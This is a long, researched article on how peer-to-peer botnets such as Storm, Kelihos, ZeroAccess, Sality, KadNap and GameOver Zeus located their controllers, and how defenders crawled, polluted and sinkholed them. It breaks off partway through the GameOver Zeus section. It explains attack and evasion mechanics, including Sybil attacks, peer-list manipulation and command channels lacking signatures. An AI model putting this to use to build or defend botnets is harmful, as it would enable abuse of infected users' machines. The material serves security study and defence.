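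The group also had to keep blocking names for as long as any infected machine went on computing them, without any further effort by the operators. Nearly all the national registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009. Some then said they would stop blocking version C's names, partly because of the time it took. Piscitello concludes that blocking names at the registries does not scale, because an operator can always add more names and more countries, and each addition gives the defenders another chance to make a mistake.

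The Rendon Group asked several members of the Conficker Working Group whether they could have handled two threats the size of Conficker at once. One thought they would have found a way. Another said there was "no chance". A third thought it had already happened, and that the banking malware Zeus had grown so large partly because everybody was busy with Conficker. The operators of GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of that malware, later used generated domain names as their fallback channel.

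## Storm and commands stored in a distributed hash table

The Conficker Working Group could block generated domain names because every domain name belongs to some registry. Storm, a spam botnet that appeared almost two years before Conficker, found its command servers through a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup system with no registries. A DHT spreads stored values over many machines, each responsible for a range of keys.

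### Looking up a key

File-sharing programs made distributed hash tables popular because the tables let a user find out who has a copy of a film without asking a central index, which a court could shut down. *Kademlia* (Maymounkov and Mazières, 2002) describes the design that both Storm's table and BitTorrent's follow. The design is meant to keep lookups quick in a network where any machine can go offline at any moment.

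Each machine picks a random number as its identifier. Each key is a number of the same length, typically the hash of a file or a search word. Kademlia measures the distance between two such numbers with the XOR operation, which compares them in binary and gives a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The result, read as a binary number, is the distance. For example, the distance between 1011 and 0111 is 1100, or 12. The more leading digits two numbers share, the closer they are.

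For example, in a network of six machines with four-digit binary identifiers, a value published under key 13 (1101 in binary) goes to the machine whose identifier is nearest the key.

| Machine | Identifier in binary | XOR with 1101 | Distance from key 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0010 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1000 | 8 |
| 7 | 0111 | 1010 | 10 |
| 9 | 1001 | 0100 | 4 |
| 12 | 1100 | 0001 | 1 |
| 15 | 1111 | 0010 | 2 |

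Machine 12 therefore stores it. Suppose machine 2 then looks up the value. Machines keep many contacts close to themselves and only a few far away, so machine 2 has addresses for 5 and 7 but for just one machine in the other half of the range, 9. Of these three, 9 is nearest to the key, so machine 2 queries it. Machine 9 replies with the address of 12, which is closer. Machine 2 queries 12, which has no closer contact and returns the value. The machine named in each reply usually matches the key in at least one more leading binary digit, so about 20 steps are enough in a network of a million machines (2^20 is roughly a million).

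Overnet, the file-sharing network that Storm joined, used 128-bit identifiers. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) explain in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* that, for redundancy, a searching machine asked three others at once, and a publisher stored each value on twenty machines, not all of them near the key, and repeated this from time to time. Anyone could publish anything under any key, which mattered much more for Storm than for sharing films.

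### What Storm kept in the table

Holz and colleagues caught the first Storm email on 29 December 2006. The name comes from messages sent in January 2007 about Kyrill, a windstorm that had hit Europe. People who opened the attachment or followed the link infected their PCs. The software carried the addresses of enough Overnet machines to join the network. Overnet still had ordinary users, although its official program had shut down in early 2006.

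A Storm bot set its clock from an internet time service, then computed a key from the date and a random number between 0 and 31. All bots running the same version therefore chose from the same 32 keys on any given day. The operators knew those keys and published entries under them. An entry looked like the name of a video file, but its digits encoded an internet address. The bot contacted that address and received orders to send spam or flood a website.

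The hash table held only the locations of the machines that gave orders. *Inside the Storm* (Stewart, 2008), a conference talk by a SecureWorks security researcher, describes five levels of machines. Bots behind home routers formed the bottom level and sent the spam. Reachable bots formed the second level and relayed traffic. The next two levels were proxies, which passed on traffic to hide its source, and the top level was a single web server.

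The operators used the table twice to connect these levels. A newly infected reachable bot published its address under one of the day's keys. The proxies searched for those keys, found the bot and sent it a list of proxies to relay for. The bot then published its address again under a key computed from the date 1,900 years earlier, and the spamming bots searched for the keys computed from those older dates.

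So Storm was a hybrid of the peer-to-peer and central-server designs. Its bots looked up a relay in Overnet, while Aisuru's bots would look up a domain name, but both lookups led to a server. Storm's operators gained a directory that nobody could seize and relays that were easy to replace. But they still rented the proxies from hosting companies, according to Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues in *Spamcraft*.

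### Fake machines and false entries

Storm's keys were as predictable as Conficker's domain names. Holz and colleagues repeatedly ran the bot on an isolated test machine, recording the key it searched for and resetting the machine each time, until no new keys appeared. One machine reliably produced all 32 keys for the day, and setting its clock forward produced the keys for later days. The researchers did not need to understand the bot's code, so the operators could not have stopped them merely by changing the formula that generated the keys.

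Joining the network was just as easy. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many false identities. Holz and colleagues added 2^24 of them, almost 17 million, to Storm's networks. Their program could run thousands on one computer. The fake machines contacted each real one, which then added a fake to its contact list. When a real machine later queried that fake for a key, the reply listed other fakes closer to the key, and the search ended at a machine the researchers ran. This let them record what bots published and searched for.

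They then tried to cut the bots off from a key with an Eclipse attack, which places nodes so that a target's messages must pass through them. In the six-machine example, a defender's machine that joined with identifier 13 would be at distance zero from the key, so searches for the key would end there. The same group had used this attack successfully in KAD, another file-sharing network. It failed against Storm because Overnet scattered copies of each entry across the whole range of identifiers, and the planted nodes surrounded only one point in that range.

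Pollution worked better. The researchers published a very large number of false entries under a Storm key, targeting every machine whose identifier shared the key's first four digits. Each round took about five seconds and tried about 2,200 machines, of which about 400 accepted the entries. Within minutes, Storm's own entries had almost disappeared from the results of ordinary searches, because those searches stop once they have enough answers and the false entries were enough. A search that asked every machine in the network could still find the real entries, and they returned to ordinary searches when the researchers stopped publishing.

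Holz and colleagues conclude that polluting all of Storm's keys would disrupt the botnet's communication. Their experiment supports this only in part, because they polluted one key and checked what their own search program found, without measuring how many bots lost contact. The several versions of Storm running at once used roughly 1,000 keys a day in total, so a defender would have had to pollute all of those keys continuously. The operators could also have changed how bots searched, though this would have created much more traffic.

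Davis, Fernandez and colleagues (2008) simulated a less noisy approach in *Sybil attacks as a mitigation strategy against the Storm botnet*, using fake machines that work their way into the bots' peer lists and then disrupt or reroute the real traffic. The fakes have to stay online and answer like bots, or the real bots will drop them, but they can ignore orders to send spam. A defender needs more fakes when the botnet is growing faster, because new infections dilute them. The simulations also varied the length of the attack and the size of the peer list. The study did not test the attack on the live botnet, where the operators could have responded.

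In October 2007 the operators began moving Storm to a private copy of Overnet, in which bots scrambled every message with a fixed key. Stewart thinks they were responding to the fakes and curious researchers that filled Overnet. But the key was inside every bot, so researchers soon had it and could join the new network. The move helped them, because no innocent file-sharers used the private network. It also split the botnet, since bots running the old version could not understand the new messages. About 5,000 machines were still stranded on the old network in early 2008.

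### Counting bots among researchers

Press reports at the time put Storm at one to ten million machines. Holz and colleagues wrote a crawler, a program that maps a network by asking each machine for its contacts. It could cover all of Overnet in under a minute. From October 2007 to early February 2008, they found 45,000 to 80,000 machines online there at once, including ordinary file-sharers. Only 5,000 to 6,000 a day published entries that were certainly Storm's, but bots behind routers never published any, so the number of bots in Overnet lay somewhere between the two counts. In the private network, they counted 15,000 to 30,000 bots at a time in January 2008.

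*The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, explains why other counts were so much higher. The group had tracked Storm since June 2007. Over a typical day, counting identifiers gave more than 900,000 bots and counting addresses gave more than 300,000, but the real number was probably below 40,000.

Changing addresses account for some of the gap, as they did with Conficker. Other researchers' activity accounts for much of the rest. On 4 April 2008 Kanich and colleagues saw seven other parties active in Storm's private network, in Germany, Iran, Sweden, France and the United States. The German one was flooding it with thousands of false addresses. On 10 March somebody had made 5,000 non-existent machines appear within a short time. The San Diego crawler used a new random identifier for every message, so it would have looked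 like millions of bots to anyone counting identifiers. Holz and colleagues had found experiments from San Diego in their data and removed them.

Kanich and colleagues could separate bots from impostors because Storm's author had made a mistake. The bot's random number generator could produce only 32,767 different identifiers, so any machine with an identifier outside that set was not a bot. This let them check the rules of thumb they had used before. One rule was to treat every machine that didn't attach file descriptions to its entries as a bot. It had labelled 94 per cent of the machines seen on Overnet in one day as Storm, when the true share was 35 per cent. Another rule, based on Storm's known keys, had picked out a single machine.

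Routers also caused undercounts. On 28 January 2008 the group changed its crawler to answer bots' queries, which kept home routers from closing the connection, and to take identifiers near popular keys. Its count of active machines rose from 22,833 to 37,472 in two days. The earlier figure is within the range Holz and colleagues gave for January, so their count may have been too low for the same reason.

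### Outsiders giving the orders

When a Storm bot contacted a relay, the relay sent it a short number and the bot had to return the right answer. This check helped the operators recognise their bots, but it gave the bots no way to verify who was commanding them. Stewart notes that Storm used RSA, a public-key method, for the list of proxies sent to reachable bots. The orders to the spamming bots had no such protection. Nugache had signed its orders since 2006, so Storm's author had an example to follow.

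In the spring of 2008, researchers exploited this on the live botnet to learn how many people buy from spam. For CCIED's *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and others ran some of Storm's relays and altered the orders passing through them, so that links in nearly half a billion spam emails led to harmless imitations of the advertised sites. The bots would have sent spam anyway, and the researchers installed nothing on them.

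On 29 December 2008, four German researchers demonstrated how to take over Storm in *Stormfucker* (Wicherski, Werner and colleagues, 2008), a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. According to Heise Security's *Storm Worm botnet cracked wide open* (2009), they wrote a program that joined the peer-to-peer network and answered bots searching for a command server, directing them to the researchers' own server. That server could then make a bot download and run any program, including one the team had written to remove Storm.

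They did this only with bots in their laboratory. Heise estimated that about 100,000 infected machines remained, but under section 303a of the German Penal Code, unlawfully changing data on other people's computers is punishable by up to two years in prison. Owners could also have sued if the removal had damaged their PCs.

Leder and Werner, two of the four, later described the difficulties in more detail in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures*, written with Peter Martini of the University of Bonn. They point out that asking every owner first would take too long, since operators who noticed the clean-up could order their bots to stop the removal tool. Cleaning machines only in the countries that agreed would leave the operators with the rest of the botnet and time to fix the flaw, and would show rival criminals how to install their own software. Some infected machines might also be medical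 devices, for which a failed removal could be dangerous.

They still favoured active measures, because botnets were doing enormous damage and conventional methods weren't keeping up. They suggested an international body with the authority to take such measures. According to Softpedia (2009), Heise's commentator complained that nobody was even discussing what the law would have to allow. The complaint seems fair, since the FBI later had a court order for its Qakbot clean-up. The laboratory test could not show whether a clean-up of 100,000 unknown machines would have gone well, particularly if the operators had fought back.

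### How Storm ended

By the time of the demonstration, Storm had stopped working. Marshal, an email-security company, estimated that it sent 20 per cent of the world's spam at its peak in September 2007 and 2 per cent by January 2008. The Register's *Storm botnet blows itself out* (2008) attributes the fall to Microsoft and to competition from rival botnets. Microsoft added Storm to its monthly Windows removal tool in September 2007, and the tool cleaned 274,372 PCs in the first month after that.

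*Microsoft Gives Storm a Lashing* (2008), a reposted Computerworld story, reports that in April 2008 Jimmy Kuo of Microsoft claimed that Storm's operators had given up because "they realized they were in our gun sights". His claim was premature, because within days Kreibich and colleagues began a ten-day experiment in which they saw 36,037 bots collecting spam orders through their relays.

Kreibich and colleagues date the end of Storm to 21 September 2008, when the servers its operators rented went offline. The hash table and many of the bots remained, but the bots no longer received orders. Removing the hosted servers had the same effect on Storm as on ordinary central-server botnets, and Microsoft's cleaning of infected computers had made the botnet less worth rebuilding.

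In April 2010 a new program appeared that looked very much like Storm. Leder (2010), in *A Breeze of Storm*, found that it used the same configuration file as the last version of Storm, but that its author had replaced the peer-to-peer channel with ordinary web requests.

### KadNap

The idea came back in 2025 with a botnet of home routers. In August, Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the carrier Lumen, noticed more than 10,000 Asus routers connecting to the same few servers. Its report *Silence of the hops* (10 March 2026) named the malware KadNap and put the botnet at about 14,000 devices a day, 60 per cent of them in the United States. The operators sell access to these devices through a service called Doppelganger, which lets criminals make their traffic appear to come from somebody's home. Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs told Ars Technica (2026) that KadNap gets in through flaws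 that owners have not patched.

A router infected with KadNap joins BitTorrent's hash table, which millions of legitimate programs use, and searches there for other infected devices under a key computed partly from the time. It contacts one of them and is passed along to a final peer, which supplies a file with the addresses of the command servers. The router then connects to a server directly. As with Storm, the table hides how bots find the server, and the searches look much like normal file-sharing. KadNap's bots also decrypt the messages they get from peers, but the decryption key is stored in the malware, and anyone with a sample can extract it.

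Claims that KadNap is hard to take down look exaggerated in light of Lumen's findings. The Rutgers University course notes *DHTs, Botnets, and KadNap* conclude that defenders have no single target to block, and the Ars Technica headline calls the malware "highly resistant to takedowns". In a true Kademlia network, the last machine in a lookup changes as machines come and go. But in every KadNap sample since August 2025, Lumen's Black Lotus Labs saw the same two machines in the last position before the command servers. The operators apparently kept them there to stay in control. There were also only three or four command servers at a time, and all the Asus routers, which made up more than half the botnet, used two of them.

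Lumen has blocked all traffic on its network to and from this control infrastructure and is publishing the addresses so that others can do the same. As with Aisuru, the operators can rent new machines, but as long as they route every lookup through two fixed machines, researchers with a fresh sample should be able to find the replacements. Lumen doesn't claim in its announcement to have cleaned any routers or identified the operators.

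## How defenders map and isolate botnets built on peer lists

Storm and KadNap are unusual among peer-to-peer botnets because they use a hash table. Of the eight families that Rossow and colleagues compared, only Storm used one, and all eleven botnets they found running in November 2012 spread their messages by gossip. In a gossip network, each bot exchanges messages with the bots on its peer list, which pass them on until nearly every bot has them. No machine is responsible for any particular key, so defenders have no key to predict or pollute.

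In most of these botnets, as in the earlier example of 1,000 bots, each bot contacted its peers at intervals and requested whatever was new. Nugache's bots sent orders on without waiting for requests, and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus used both methods. Requesting suits a network in which most machines are behind home routers.

Peer lists go out of date quickly because people switch off their computers and internet providers reassign addresses. A bot therefore keeps contacting the peers on its list, removes those that don't reply and asks the others for new addresses. Defenders use this process to get into the botnet.

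### The botnet as a graph

Rossow and colleagues model a botnet built on peer lists as a directed graph. Each peer is a vertex, and an edge runs from bot *u* to bot *v* if *u*'s peer list contains *v*'s address. The edge is directed because *v* need not list *u* in return. A bot's out-degree is the number of entries on its own list, and its in-degree is the number of other lists that include it. They sort peers into those that others can contact, those that can only make outgoing connections, usually because they are behind a router, and those that are offline but still on somebody's list.

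A botnet of seven peers is enough to see how this works.

| Peer | Status | Its peer list | In-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reachable | B, C | 4 |
| B | Reachable | A, C | 3 |
| C | Reachable | A, G | 4 |
| D | Behind a router | A, B | 0 |
| E | Behind a router | A, C | 0 |
| F | Behind a router | B, C | 0 |
| G | Offline | – | 1 |

If the operator places an order on C, then A, B, E and F collect it at their next check, and D gets it a round later from A or B. In-degree therefore measures how much a peer matters to the spread of orders. In-degree is hard to measure in a real botnet because defenders would have to read every list, including the lists of bots that nobody can contact.

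A defender who has only A's address can request A's list, then the lists of B and C. This gives him four addresses, one of which (G) never replies. He doesn't find D, E or F, half of the running bots, because no list contains them.

The model rests on two premises. Peers have to cooperate, since a bot that ignored other machines would never get any orders, and they cannot securely authenticate one another without a central authority. Even with such an authority, a defender could infect his own computer and have it admitted like any other.

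Defenders can therefore join the botnet, and the bots will then accept some addresses from them. In the model, defenders can change the botnet's structure only by adding or deleting edges.

### Crawlers and sensors

A crawler, like those researchers used on Storm, repeats the search that started from A across a whole botnet. A sensor is a node that the defender places in the botnet to wait for other bots. They learn its address, store it and contact it during their regular checks. Bots behind routers do the same, so D, E and F become visible to the defender once A, B or C has passed them the sensor's address.

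In November 2012 Rossow and colleagues ran crawlers and sensors against the same botnets for 24 hours. They had placed the sensors three weeks earlier and checked that the daily number of contacts had stabilised. They used sensors only in botnets that communicate by UDP, a protocol for sending single packets without first opening a connection, so they had only crawler figures for Kelihos.

| Botnet | Addresses the crawler collected | Of these, addresses that answered | Addresses that contacted the sensor |
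|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 |
| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess v2, largest of four networks | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 |
| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | 1,877 | No sensor |

The sensor logged 41 times as many addresses as the crawler in the larger Sality network, three times as many in Zeus, and only 1.3 times as many in ZeroAccess. The gap was widest for Sality because its bots listed only reachable peers and gave out one random entry per request. ZeroAccess bots listed any address they received, so a crawler could find even machines behind routers.

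In the ZeroAccess network, the sensor saw 96 per cent of the addresses that had answered the crawler, but only 73 per cent of all the addresses the crawler had collected. Rossow and colleagues presume that many of the rest were invalid. A crawler can't check an address behind a router, but a sensor sometimes can, because a bot that contacts it opens a path through its own router for the reply. The researchers used these paths to confirm that 98 per cent of the ZeroAccess v2 peers that contacted their sensors answered as real bots would. Checking addresses matters because researchers pass them to internet providers, who then contact their customers.

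Only a small minority of peers were reachable, meaning that anyone could contact them. In the larger Sality network, 8,244 addresses answered the crawler, while 912,090 contacted the sensor. The sensor counted some machines more than once, so the true gap is smaller. But even if every Sality bot had used ten different addresses that day, only about 9 per cent of the bots would have been reachable, and the whole network depended on those few thousand machines.

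Counting addresses can overstate the number of machines in a botnet, as Zeus shows. Each Zeus bot had an ID computed from the computer's name and its hard drive, so the researchers could count IDs as well as addresses. Over a day, the number of IDs recorded by their sensor levelled off towards 140,000 while the number of addresses kept rising. On average, 19 per cent of the IDs appeared at more than one address within 24 hours. Most of these stayed within one large block of addresses, probably because an internet provider had given them new ones, and the rest moved between networks, as a laptop does. Sality's bots do not normally share their IDs, so researchers cannot correct its count of 912,090 addresses in this way.

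Coverage of the Sality takedown also confused addresses with devices. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices, but Europol's figure of 11 million was for addresses. Even Europol's peak figure of one million machines may be a count of addresses, since the two Sality networks together had 1,007,899 addresses on one day in 2012.

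A map of a botnet soon becomes inaccurate. Zeus gained up to 25,000 new infections a day, and more of its bots were online during working hours in Europe and the United States. Rossow and colleagues also had to exclude two other parties that were crawling Zeus under random IDs, as the San Diego group had done with the impostors in Storm.

### From sensor to sinkhole

The methods that get a sensor onto many bots' peer lists also work for a sinkhole. Rossow and colleagues divide a sinkholing attack into announcing the sinkhole, isolating the bots from one another, and keeping them away from any fallback channel.

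In the seven-peer example, the defender announces a sinkhole, X, by sending its address to A, B and C. He can't send anything to D, E or F, which are behind routers, but they learn about X when they next request addresses from the others. Then he has to delete every edge that doesn't point to X. He can send false updates to A, B and C directly, but he must wait for D, E and F to contact X before he can reply with a false list. If he leaves A on D's list and A still gets orders, D will get them through A.

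When the defender has finished, the sinkhole is the only reachable peer on every bot's list. The peer-to-peer botnet has in effect become a central-server botnet, with the defender's machine as the server.

A fallback channel can undo this. The defender can block the channel, for instance by taking over a domain name, or avoid triggering it. Kelihos bots tried their fallback only if they could reach none of their peers, so the sinkhole just had to keep answering. Bots in GameOver Zeus, as the peer-to-peer Zeus botnet came to be called, had a stricter test.

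Partitioning is a related attack in which the defender deletes edges until the botnet splits into pieces that cannot communicate, or even into single bots. This leaves no sinkhole for the operator to attack, whereas a sinkhole is easy to spot because so many bots connect to it. But the defender also loses contact with the bots, so he can't record which machines are infected and notify their owners, correct a mistake, or respond if the operator finds a way back. Against Kelihos, partitioning would also have sent every isolated bot straight to its fallback channel.

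Rossow and colleagues tested partitioning on live botnets, but only one bot at a time. Bots behind routers stayed isolated because no other bot could contact them to repair their peer lists. Reachable bots recovered quickly because other bots still listed them, contacted them and gave them new addresses. Partitioning therefore has to hit the whole network at once, and Rossow and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort.

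How hard a botnet is to sinkhole depends largely on which peer-list entries a bot will replace, and how many at a time. Rossow and colleagues reconstructed these replacement rules from the bots' code and tested them with prototype attacks on the botnets that were still running.

| Botnet | Entries that new addresses replace | Entries a defender can replace in one exchange | Fallback channel |
|---|---|---|---|
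| Waledac | The oldest | The whole list | Fast-flux domain names |
| Kelihos | The oldest | The whole list | Fast-flux domain names |
| ZeroAccess v1 | The oldest | The whole list | None |
| ZeroAccess v2 | The oldest | 16 | None |
| Sality | Those with a low reputation | 1 for each address the defender uses | None |

### Waledac and Kelihos

Waledac appeared in December 2008, three months after Storm's servers went offline, and researchers took it for Storm's successor. It was also partly centralised. Most of its bots sent spam and got their instructions through a layer of other bots, which relayed messages from servers run by the operators. The spamming bots contacted their peers every 30 seconds, exchanged up to 100 addresses at once and preferred the most recent, so false addresses could replace real ones very quickly. Rossow and colleagues credit Stock and others with the first successful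 attack on a gossip botnet, which targeted Waledac. Waledac's author had also repeated a mistake from Storm by leaving the botnet's orders unsigned.

Kelihos followed in late 2010, shortly after defenders had dismantled Waledac. It did sign its orders, but its bots still replaced older peers with newer ones. Microsoft and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky used this against the botnet in September 2011. Defenders crawled the network and sent false peer lists to every bot they could contact. They could reach only a small part of the botnet, but those bots passed the false entries on.

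Six months later defenders did the same to the second version. SecureWorks, a security company, counted 118,000 infected systems by their IDs, according to Sophos (2012). Each bot listed up to 250 others, so the network formed almost a single cluster. A network that dense survives the loss of many machines, but its links spread the sinkhole's address as efficiently as they spread spam orders.

Within about a week the operators had abandoned this version, and a third was already spreading. They could buy new bots to replace the ones defenders took, because they distributed Kelihos through pay-per-install programs, in which affiliates earn a fee for every machine they infect.

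Rossow and colleagues found that the third version used effectively the same protocol and predicted that the same attack would work again. It still worked in 2017, against a fifth generation that had been running since the summer of 2013. CrowdStrike had estimated its size at 50,000 to 75,000 machines. After the defenders spread a false peer list, 50,541 infections contacted the sinkhole, so the operation seems to have caught most of the botnet.

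CrowdStrike describes each new version of Kelihos as more robust than the last. The operators had added several layers of encryption and changed them often, so researchers had to keep reverse-engineering the bot. But the operators evidently never stopped it from accepting false peer lists. The difference by 2017 was that Levashov was under arrest.

### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess installed other malware on the computers it infected. It consisted of seven separate networks, three running an older version and four a newer one. The sensors of Rossow and colleagues logged a combined 1.4 million or so addresses a day in the four newer networks.

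Its bots constantly broadcast the addresses of live peers, and a new entry in a bot's peer list usually lasted only a few seconds before another overwrote it. A defender could broadcast a sinkhole's address the same way but had to keep repeating it. The broadcasts didn't reach bots behind routers, which learned the sinkhole's address only from their reachable peers. Once they had it, their routers helped the defender by blocking later broadcasts that would have replaced it.

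A ZeroAccess bot kept the 256 entries with the most recent timestamps, so a defender could clear its list by sending invalid addresses with newer timestamps. Bots running the newer version also accepted lists they hadn't requested. Rossow and colleagues' prototype completely overwrote the lists in both versions, and they expected a sustained attack to succeed eventually.

On 1 October 2013, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Symantec had taken down "a sizeable chunk" of ZeroAccess. Symantec may have taken down only part of the botnet because it was large and divided into separate networks, each of which needed its own stream of false announcements.

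ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets of its time, although it was fairly simple to sinkhole. Rossow and colleagues found no way to remove real peers from the lists of Miner, a botnet that generated bitcoins, yet Miner stopped operating after eight months without a takedown. A botnet's long life is therefore weak evidence that it was hard to attack, and this also applies to Sality, the oldest of these botnets.

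### Why Sality looked safe in 2013

The peer-to-peer version of Sality appeared in early 2008. Its bots shared web addresses for downloading other malware. Rossow and colleagues found two separate Sality networks, known as version 3 and version 4.

Each bot kept a reputation score for every peer on its list. The score rose when the peer answered correctly and fell when it did not. Bots recommended only high-scoring peers to one another, and new addresses could replace only low-scoring peers.

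Rossow and colleagues gradually got a sinkhole into the Sality network by writing a program that followed the botnet's protocol strictly. The bots gave the program a high score and recommended it to many others, including bots behind routers.

Removing the real peers was much harder. Suppose bot D lists A and B, both with high scores, and then adds sinkhole X. D now contacts X regularly, but it still contacts A and B and receives the operator's orders through them. The researchers found that they could disable an entry by forging a message that seemed to come from the listed peer, which changed the port number stored with that peer's address. But this did not work on bots behind routers, which were the vast majority, because messages they had not requested could not reach them.

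Researchers concluded in 2013 that Sality's design was extremely resilient to the sinkholing methods they had then, because those methods could not remove well-regarded peers from the peer lists kept by bots behind routers.

### 31 August 2026

CrowdStrike disrupted the Sality botnet by exploiting how its bots maintain their peer lists, according to the company's explanation quoted in *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026). Every 40 minutes, a Sality bot checks whether the reachable peers on its list, which CrowdStrike calls super peers, are still online, and it eventually deletes those that repeatedly fail to answer. CrowdStrike manipulated the protocol during this check so that the bots deleted their real peers, then filled the empty places with sinkholes.

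The bots behind routers, which had been out of reach in 2013, start these checks themselves, so their routers let the replies in. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation* (2026), when one of these bots called in, the team emptied its peer list. The reputation scheme could not prevent this because it rewarded any machine that answered properly, and a well-run sinkhole answers more reliably than a home computer.

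Sality had no fallback channel, but its orders directed bots to download programs from websites, so authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also seized domains. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* notes that infected machines could otherwise have downloaded new malware from the European domains.

Rossow and colleagues had warned that a botnet that installs other programs can recover through any of them that can download and run files, and they advised defenders to rule this out before sinkholing. If one of the programs that Sality installed over the years can do this, the operator might still use it to get some of his bots back.

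The police involvement also mattered legally. Sinkholing a peer-to-peer botnet changes data on other people's computers, and a German law against doing so had limited the Storm researchers to laboratory work in 2008. Rossow and colleagues note the argument that sinkholing does no additional harm, because infected machines already exchange messages with unknown machines. That seems right for Sality, whose bots would have edited the same lists 40 minutes later. Still, the police who took part came from four countries, and the infected machines were spread over several continents. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026) places the operation close to the shifting boundary between defending networks and attacking them.

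CrowdStrike initially put the number of infected machines at over 15,000. Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* gives a figure of more than 33,000, reported on 4 September. A rise like this would be expected from a sinkhole, because a computer that was off on the day of the takedown appears only when it is next turned on. Some of the increase could also come from counting the same machines twice, as with every earlier botnet.

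### Why the takedown worked

CrowdStrike emphasises that Sality's operator could not update it, so its weaknesses were permanent. The record supports this, as bots checked their peers every 40 minutes in 2012 and still did in 2026. Version 4 corrected a serious flaw in how bots downloaded files, but only on newly infected machines. These formed a separate network, which had about a tenth as many addresses as version 3's in November 2012.

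But Sality's protocol was just as fixed in 2013, when Rossow and colleagues could not break it. And defenders sinkholed Kelihos at least three times although its operators kept changing it. So an unchangeable protocol was neither enough for a takedown nor necessary for one. It mainly gave researchers years to study an unchanging target and left the operator unable to respond once the attack began. Kelihos's operators could move to a new version within a week, while Sality's operator can't repair lost bots.

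Preparation better explains the timing of the Sality takedown. According to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), Europol had been helping police forces find and take down Sality infrastructure since 2017, and the partners held weekly coordination calls in the final weeks. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike called the operation "the most complex botnet takeover we have ever done". He could compare it with earlier work, having helped demonstrate the takeover of Storm in 2008, written Kaspersky's account of the first Kelihos takedown in 2011 and co-written the 2013 paper that judged Sality extremely resilient. That paper had identified the missing step, and CrowdStrike supplied it by reverse-engineering the bot more thoroughly.

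The long preparation is weaker evidence that the takedown was hard than it looks. The police cooperated for nine years but may not have worked on the peer-to-peer network continuously, and all these descriptions come from participants, who have reason to stress the operation's difficulty. Sality may also have lasted partly because nobody made stopping it a priority. According to The Record, the cryptocurrency thefts that CrowdStrike traced to it would have supported one criminal with few expenses.

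The botnet had also shrunk. In 2012 the sensors had logged about a million Sality addresses in a day, while CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* reports more than 15,000 machines just before the takedown. No plausible correction for the difference between counting addresses and counting machines would close the gap.

A smaller network takes fewer resources to attack. Rossow and colleagues had warned that attacking networks of millions of peers requires significant resources, perhaps for a long time. If the 2012 proportion of reachable peers still held, fewer than 150 of the 15,000 bots would have been reachable. The real number was probably higher, because changing addresses inflated the total in 2012, but even several times as many would be manageable to attack at once. The bots behind routers also had fewer real peers left to help them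 recover.

Size doesn't seem to have been the obstacle in 2013, though. The researchers failed to remove well-regarded peers from individual bots behind routers, which would have been just as hard in a network of 15,000. I expect CrowdStrike's method would have worked on a million machines too, but it would have taken more work and given the operator more time to notice.

The evidence suggests that reverse-engineering made the takedown possible, the botnet's decline made it easier, and the fixed protocol makes it hard to undo.

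The operator could still start again with newly infected machines, as the people behind Kelihos did. Officials have not named him, but CrowdStrike believes he works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, where the police forces that took part in the operation cannot detain him.

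## GameOver Zeus and its takedown in 2014

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of the Zeus banking malware, had several routes between its bots and their operator. Bots took updates from one another, sent stolen passwords through a chain of relays, and could fall back on generated domain names. Defenders attacked the botnet three times before 2014 and each time left at least one route open. On 30 May 2014 they attacked all the routes at once, and the operator never regained control of the bots.

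### Why the operators left central servers

Zeus began in the mid-2000s as a kit that a criminal could buy and run from his own server. When the owner of an infected computer opened a bank's website, Zeus changed the page inside the browser. It might add a box asking for a one-time login code, then display a false maintenance message while the thieves used the code. The author of Zeus called himself Slavik. US prosecutors say he is Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian from Anapa on the Black Sea.

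Every copy of the Zeus kit depended on its buyer's server, and security companies learned to find and block those servers routinely. Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues think this was why the peer-to-peer version split off in September 2011 (*Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*).

*Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a talk by investigators from the Dutch security company Fox-IT, CrowdStrike and the FBI, dates the first private version to September 2010. That version already used generated domain names. About a year later, on 11 September 2011, the operators sent their existing bots an update that added the peer network. At first the bots also kept reporting to a web page called gameover2.php, which gave the botnet its name. In the accompanying paper, *GameOver ZeuS*, Sandee (2015) presumes that the peers began as a backup for recovering the botnet after a takedown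 and only later became the normal channel.

Slavik had also stopped selling Zeus to anyone who wanted it. In 2010 he announced that he would no longer support it, but he went on working with a gang that called itself the "business club" and eventually had more than 50 members. Somebody leaked the source code of the old Zeus in May 2011, and other criminals soon built their own versions from it. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes the peer-to-peer version as private. Anyone could now run the central-server Zeus, but only Slavik and his customers had the peer-to-peer version, which was harder to stop.

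### Four layers

Through the peer network, the bots received new settings daily, such as which banks to attack, and a new version of the program weekly. To send an update, Slavik used a management program that joined the network like any other peer. He needed the signing key for the bots to accept the update.

Bots sent stolen data out through a series of relays. A bot that had captured a password sent it to a proxy bot, an infected machine that the operators had picked as a relay and announced to the other bots in a signed message. The proxy bot passed the data to a proxy server, which forwarded it to a back-end server where the thieves could read it. Commands came back along the same path.

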